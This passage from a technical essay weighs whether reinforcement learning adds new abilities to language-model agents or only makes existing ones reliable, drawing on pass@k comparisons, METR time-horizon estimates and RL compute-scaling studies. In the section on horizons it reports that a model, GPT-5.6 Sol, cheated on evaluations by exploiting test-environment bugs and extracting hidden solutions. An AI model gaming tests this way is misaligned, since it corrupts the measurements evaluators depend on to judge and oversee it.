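Stabilizing the server that ran the simulated apps had one of the largest effects. Before Pu and colleagues did this, similar runs levelled off at about 47%. Afterwards, comparable recipes reached 73% or 74%. When a server crash gives a correct attempt a reward of 0, the agent learns to avoid correct behaviour. CANOPY drops such attempts before computing the advantages, although Pu and colleagues didn't record how many it dropped. If they hadn't stabilized the server, they might have mistaken the effect of its faults for the limit of RL.

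### What four attempts can establish

Pu and colleagues claim that RL expanded what the base model could do. Their evidence is that one run of the trained agent scored 86.9, while the best of four runs of the base model scored 58.9. They describe the difference as capability that resampling can't reach.

Four attempts are far too few for that conclusion. By the earlier 95% bound, a model that fails a task four times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 53%. Szot and colleagues' coding model needed up to 2,048 attempts to reach its plateau. Qwen3-14B rose from 32.4% to 58.9% over its first four attempts, with no sign that it was near a plateau.

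The base model could probably already solve most of the practice tasks occasionally, since groups in which all 32 attempts failed disappeared from the training logs within about ten steps. LOOP's base model, which was older and larger, solved 97% of the same 90 tasks when resampled. If Qwen3-14B did similarly well on the test tasks when resampled, a score of 86.9 would still be below its ceiling, as Szot and colleagues' rule predicts. That is only a guess from another model and another set of tasks. Pu and colleagues could have checked it by giving the base model 256 attempts at each of the 168 normal test tasks. That would take about 43,000 attempts, a sixth of the 259,200 they used for training.

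The challenge set would be the best place to look for expansion. With 100 turns, the trained agent's lead on the normal set fell from 51 points with one attempt to 35 with four, partly because the trained agent was running out of tasks to solve. On the challenge set, where both agents still had room to improve, the lead hardly changed, from 46 points to 45. More attempts there could show whether the base model eventually catches up.

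I think CANOPY supports a narrower claim than Pu and colleagues make, but still an important one. The recipe strongly affects how much of a base model's occasional success RL turns into reliable success, and the improvement carries over to tasks and even apps that the agent never practised.

### Repairing real software

Pu and colleagues then applied the same principles to software repair. The agent must fix a reported problem in a real code repository through a command line. The repair counts only if it passes the project's own tests.

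The researchers trained the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 repositories, none of which appear in the 500-problem test set, SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt took more compute than in AppWorld, so they ran 16 per task instead of 32. They also raised the KL penalty a hundredfold and gave a reward of −0.2 when the agent produced no usable repair, to distinguish this from producing a wrong one.

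RL raised the average success rate from 31.3% to 47.9%, and the success rate for the best of four attempts from 43.8% to 58.0%. The trained agent's lead narrowed from 16.6 points with one attempt to 14.2 with four. Yue and colleagues' RL-trained mathematics models also led at four attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds. Four attempts are too few to show whether the repair agent would also lose its lead, or to find the limit of what either model can solve. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the problems they often fail have tests that reject correct solutions.

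Two other studies compare a software agent before and after RL, giving it a few attempts at each task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports SWE-bench Verified scores under two harnesses, Agentless Mini and OpenHands. *SETA* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on terminal tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Study | One attempt, before → after | Several attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 31.3% → 47.9% | 43.8% → 58.0% (4 attempts) |
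| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Agentless Mini | 41.9% → 44.3% | 55.2% → 57.4% (4 attempts) |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, OpenHands | 49.8% → 50.8% | 64.2% → 65.0% (4 attempts) |
| *SETA* | 40% → 43% | 54% → 58% (5 attempts) |

RL's lead narrowed slightly in three rows and widened in the fourth. The changes in the last three rows are too small to interpret. *SETA* gives an uncertainty of 2.5 points for its one-attempt score after training, and a 0.2-point change on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one problem.

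Larger gains in single-attempt success are common, but by themselves they don't show whether training added new strategies or reweighted existing ones. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 11.4% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified without a stronger teacher model.

### Beyond ten attempts

Szot and colleagues' coding results and Zhu and colleagues' curves both extend well beyond ten attempts, but they conflict. Szot and colleagues' agent matched its base model at large k after GRPO. Zhu and colleagues found that RL-trained models stayed ahead up to k = 128 on DeepCoder-MT, which also involves writing and revising programs. The lead also appeared when training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

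The number of turns may explain part of the disagreement. Szot and colleagues' agent could submit only two programs per attempt, while Zhu and colleagues' agent could submit ten. When Zhu and colleagues cut the turns to a quarter, their GRPO-trained model fell behind its base model. If RL mainly teaches an agent to recover from mistakes, the benefit will be hard to see when the agent can revise only once. Szot and colleagues also measured success on the training problems, which the base model had already attempted thousands of times.

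*Agent-RLVR* (2025) also suggests that the recipe affects more than one-attempt accuracy. It trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to repair software, once with guidance for the agent and once without, and compared the two trained agents with up to 32 attempts per problem. The agent trained with guidance scored higher with one attempt, and its advantage grew with more attempts. Both agents came from the same base model, so the difference at 32 attempts must come from training. But the comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether guidance added solutions or only prevented RL from losing them.

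### If the recipe sets the ceiling

If an agent's training plateaus, the developer would then have reason to check the recipe before concluding that RL can't improve the agent further. The developer could sample the base model on the hardest tasks, estimate how often it succeeds, and work out how many attempts a group needs to be useful. Checking the server for false failures would be just as important. The terminal agent T1 gained only 3.4 points when RL started from the original model. Better sampling might have changed that result, but nobody has tested this.

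Developers could also get large improvements without a bigger model or more tasks. CANOPY's AppWorld run used 90 tasks and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, about 2,700 GPU-hours. A weak result from a standard RL run could be far below what a careful run achieves, so evaluations that estimate what an open model could do after further training would need to allow for that gap.

Raising coverage by adding attempts takes more environment time as tasks get longer. A task that the agent completes once in a thousand attempts needs a group of about 1,600 for 80% coverage. If each attempt takes an hour, one group takes 1,600 hours of environment time, and training needs many groups. Pu and colleagues already had to halve their group size for software repair, which reduces coverage to 56% at a 5% success rate. For much rarer successes, easier versions of the task or a few demonstrations would probably take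 fewer resources than sampling. All of these methods also require a program that can check the result, which open-ended research tasks usually lack. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to agents that run code, with automatic checks and tens of turns.

The base model would still matter with a better recipe. As a next step, Pu and colleagues suggest giving it more knowledge of the domain before RL, because they expect this to raise the highest score that RL can reach. If they are right, AppWorld has a ceiling that depends on the base model too, and their agent may not have reached it yet.

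## Frontier models: what repeated attempts reveal without a public base model

Pu and colleagues could compare their agent with its base model because Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-14B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the pre-RL versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't sample them a thousand times to see what RL added. They can only give the finished models several attempts, compare successive models, and study how performance grows with RL compute.

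The growth in these models' time horizons needs explaining. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks these horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. It measures each task's length by timing human experts, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

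### One attempt and eight

In 2025, a participant in an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper recalculated the horizons of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first RL-trained reasoning model. The participant counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

| | GPT-4 | o1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8-fold |
| Eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3-fold |

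If RL had only made o1 more reliable, its horizon should have grown much less with eight attempts than with one, because extra attempts already make up for unreliability. Raising a task's one-attempt success rate fivefold, from 10% to 50%, raises the chance of solving it within eight attempts only from 57% to 99.6%. In the extreme case, RL would make GPT-4 always solve the tasks it used to solve at least once in eight attempts. Its one-attempt horizon would then rise from 5 minutes to 24, while its eight-attempt horizon would stay at 24 minutes.

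The participant estimated that if RL alone had lengthened horizons since 2023, the growth in horizons with eight attempts would have been barely half the growth with one. The actual ratio was about four-fifths. Also, o1 did better with one attempt than GPT-4 did with eight.

This rules out only a narrow form of reweighting, because RL can also amplify successes far too rare to appear in eight attempts. Suppose the chance p of solving a task of length t in one attempt follows

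$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{H}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. If RL multiplies the odds of success on every task by m, the horizon grows by a factor of $m^{1/\beta}$. If tasks of the same length are equally hard, eight attempts give an even chance of success at the length where one attempt succeeds 8.3% of the time. That length grows by $m^{1/\beta}$ too. Pure reweighting could therefore produce equal growth at one and eight attempts.

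Real tasks of the same length are not equally hard. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Within the six attempts METR makes at each task, retrying could therefore help on only about a third of them. But GPT-5 could still have a success rate of up to 39% on a task it failed six times.

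A bigger problem is that o1 differs from GPT-4 in more than RL. It probably started from a better base model, which would have lengthened both horizons without any RL. The participant also called the check quick and dirty, and said the difference between 7.8 and 6.3 could be noise.

### Horizons longer than the tasks

METR's estimates for 2026 models are much longer and much less certain. After correcting its analysis in March, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI noted a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

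METR can only estimate where a model starts to fail if it has enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and METR estimated its time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. METR did not consider these estimates reliable.

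Horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the human completion times and shows that plausible errors in them moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

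In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about six and a half months.

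Progress looks weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

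Figures from work inside the laboratories are also lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that models are 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length, because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR times.

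The contrast between checkable and open-ended work suggests that RL has contributed a lot to the growth in horizons. It doesn't help decide whether RL reweights existing strategies or adds new ones, since both need a reward for success.

### Several attempts at the hardest tasks

Some 2026 evaluations report repeated attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to attack. One version finished the whole attack in three of ten runs, and a later version did so in six.

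Both versions completed the attack at least once in ten attempts, so they are equal on that measure, and the apparent gain is in reliability. By the earlier per-step arithmetic, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to produce that gain. The gain may also be due to chance, because two identical models with nine successes between them in ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

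Epoch AI, a research institute, tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two in a run with a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The larger number shows that one run can understate what a model can solve, though it is not a pass@k score because the budget was not held fixed.

Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve is new in a sense that few of the earlier experiments could test, but it can't show what RL contributed. Astra's base model might have solved the same problems once in 10,000 attempts, or never, and only OpenAI can find out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining and alignment as well as RL. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI has also published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time. A comparison between two released models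 therefore combines the effects of better pretraining and more RL.

### Do gains level off with more RL?

Researchers can separate these effects by holding the base model fixed and increasing only the RL compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They measured its average one-attempt success on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, and fitted the curve

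$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $R_C$ the rate after compute C. A is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a run starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, which is close to the value for their best recipe:

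| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0% | – |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 12.0 points |
| 8,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 points |
| 16,000 | 59.4% | 1.7 points |

The formula assumes that gains level off, as they eventually must when a score can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues tested it by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, then training for another 50,000. The results stayed close to the forecast, which is evidence that the formula describes real training. The run lasted 7,400 steps, about three and a half times as long as ProRL.

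The ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generate attempts and train on them otherwise compute slightly different token probabilities. Replacing DAPO's training objective with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling substantially. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

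Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, even changing the objective made little difference to final performance. The improvements overlap, so a run with one weak component may still do well if the others are good.

The precision result matters most for the dispute because rounding errors during training can't change what the base model could do beforehand. The training recipe therefore caused the 52% ceiling and at least part of the ceiling in Szot and colleagues' coding runs.

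Model size mattered even more. Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a section added later, ranks model size as the most influential of the factors Khatri and colleagues scaled. A larger model should have a higher ceiling if the base model sets the limit, but it might also have one because it is better at learning new strategies.

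Comparing A with the base model's pass@k would be more informative. If a run levels off at 61% and the base model can solve 61% of the same problems in several thousand attempts, RL has probably reached the limit of what it could amplify. If the base model levels off at 50%, RL has gone beyond amplifying what the base model could already do. The fitted curves track only average success per attempt, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

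They also cover only mathematics and code, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. The newer *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to allocate the compute that RL uses for sampling. Khatri and colleagues had found that, for a fixed batch size, it made little difference whether they sampled more problems or more attempts per problem, though they expected clearer differences in much larger batches.

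Progress between models can continue even when the curve within one training run flattens, because a laboratory can start again with a better base model, harder tasks or a better training recipe, each with a higher ceiling. METR has seen no sign of its horizon trend slowing. It argues that fitting a curve with a ceiling would be premature, because until the trend starts to bend, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

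### Two forecasts

If RL only reweights strategies the base model already had, its gains should slow as the trained model's one-attempt success approaches the base model's success in a very large number of attempts. Suppose a base model has a horizon of one hour with one attempt and 20 hours with a thousand. Perfect reweighting would raise the one-attempt horizon to 20 hours, an increase of 4.3 doublings, which takes about 17 months at one doubling every four months. After that, horizons would grow only as fast as pretraining improved the base model or RL amplified even rarer successes.

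Yue and colleagues' mathematics results support this forecast. In the 2025 discussion of their paper, one participant accepted that small gains per step can multiply into very large gains on long tasks, but argued that these gains must soon reach a limit if RL only makes existing abilities reliable.

If RL expands what a model can do, there is no such fixed limit. Another participant replied that RL updates compound. Once training makes an unlikely behaviour common, later attempts build on it and may discover behaviour that the base model would almost never have produced. ProRL and Sun et al. make the same case from experiments in which trained models solved puzzles that their base models had failed. If they are right, progress can continue as long as developers can supply suitable tasks, reliable checks and enough compute.

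Gains could slow even if RL expands what models can do, because compute is limited. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of total compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from DeepSeek's share, a developer could increase RL compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. A tenfold increase would leave room for only about another 2.7-fold increase, and growth would then depend on the whole training budget.

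Early evidence seemed to favour a slowdown. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour horizons by then, because developers were greatly scaling up RL. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps that year. Six months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

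However, METR investigated Anthropic's internal progress in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Neither explanation depends on whether RL teaches models new strategies or reweights existing ones.

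Laboratories could test the two forecasts directly, because they have the model from just before RL. They could run that model many times on tasks of increasing length, then check whether the RL-trained model's one-attempt success rate levels off near the share of tasks the earlier model solves at least once. Starting with tasks of an hour or two would be more practical, because a thousand attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks, at one day per attempt, would take 50,000 agent-days.
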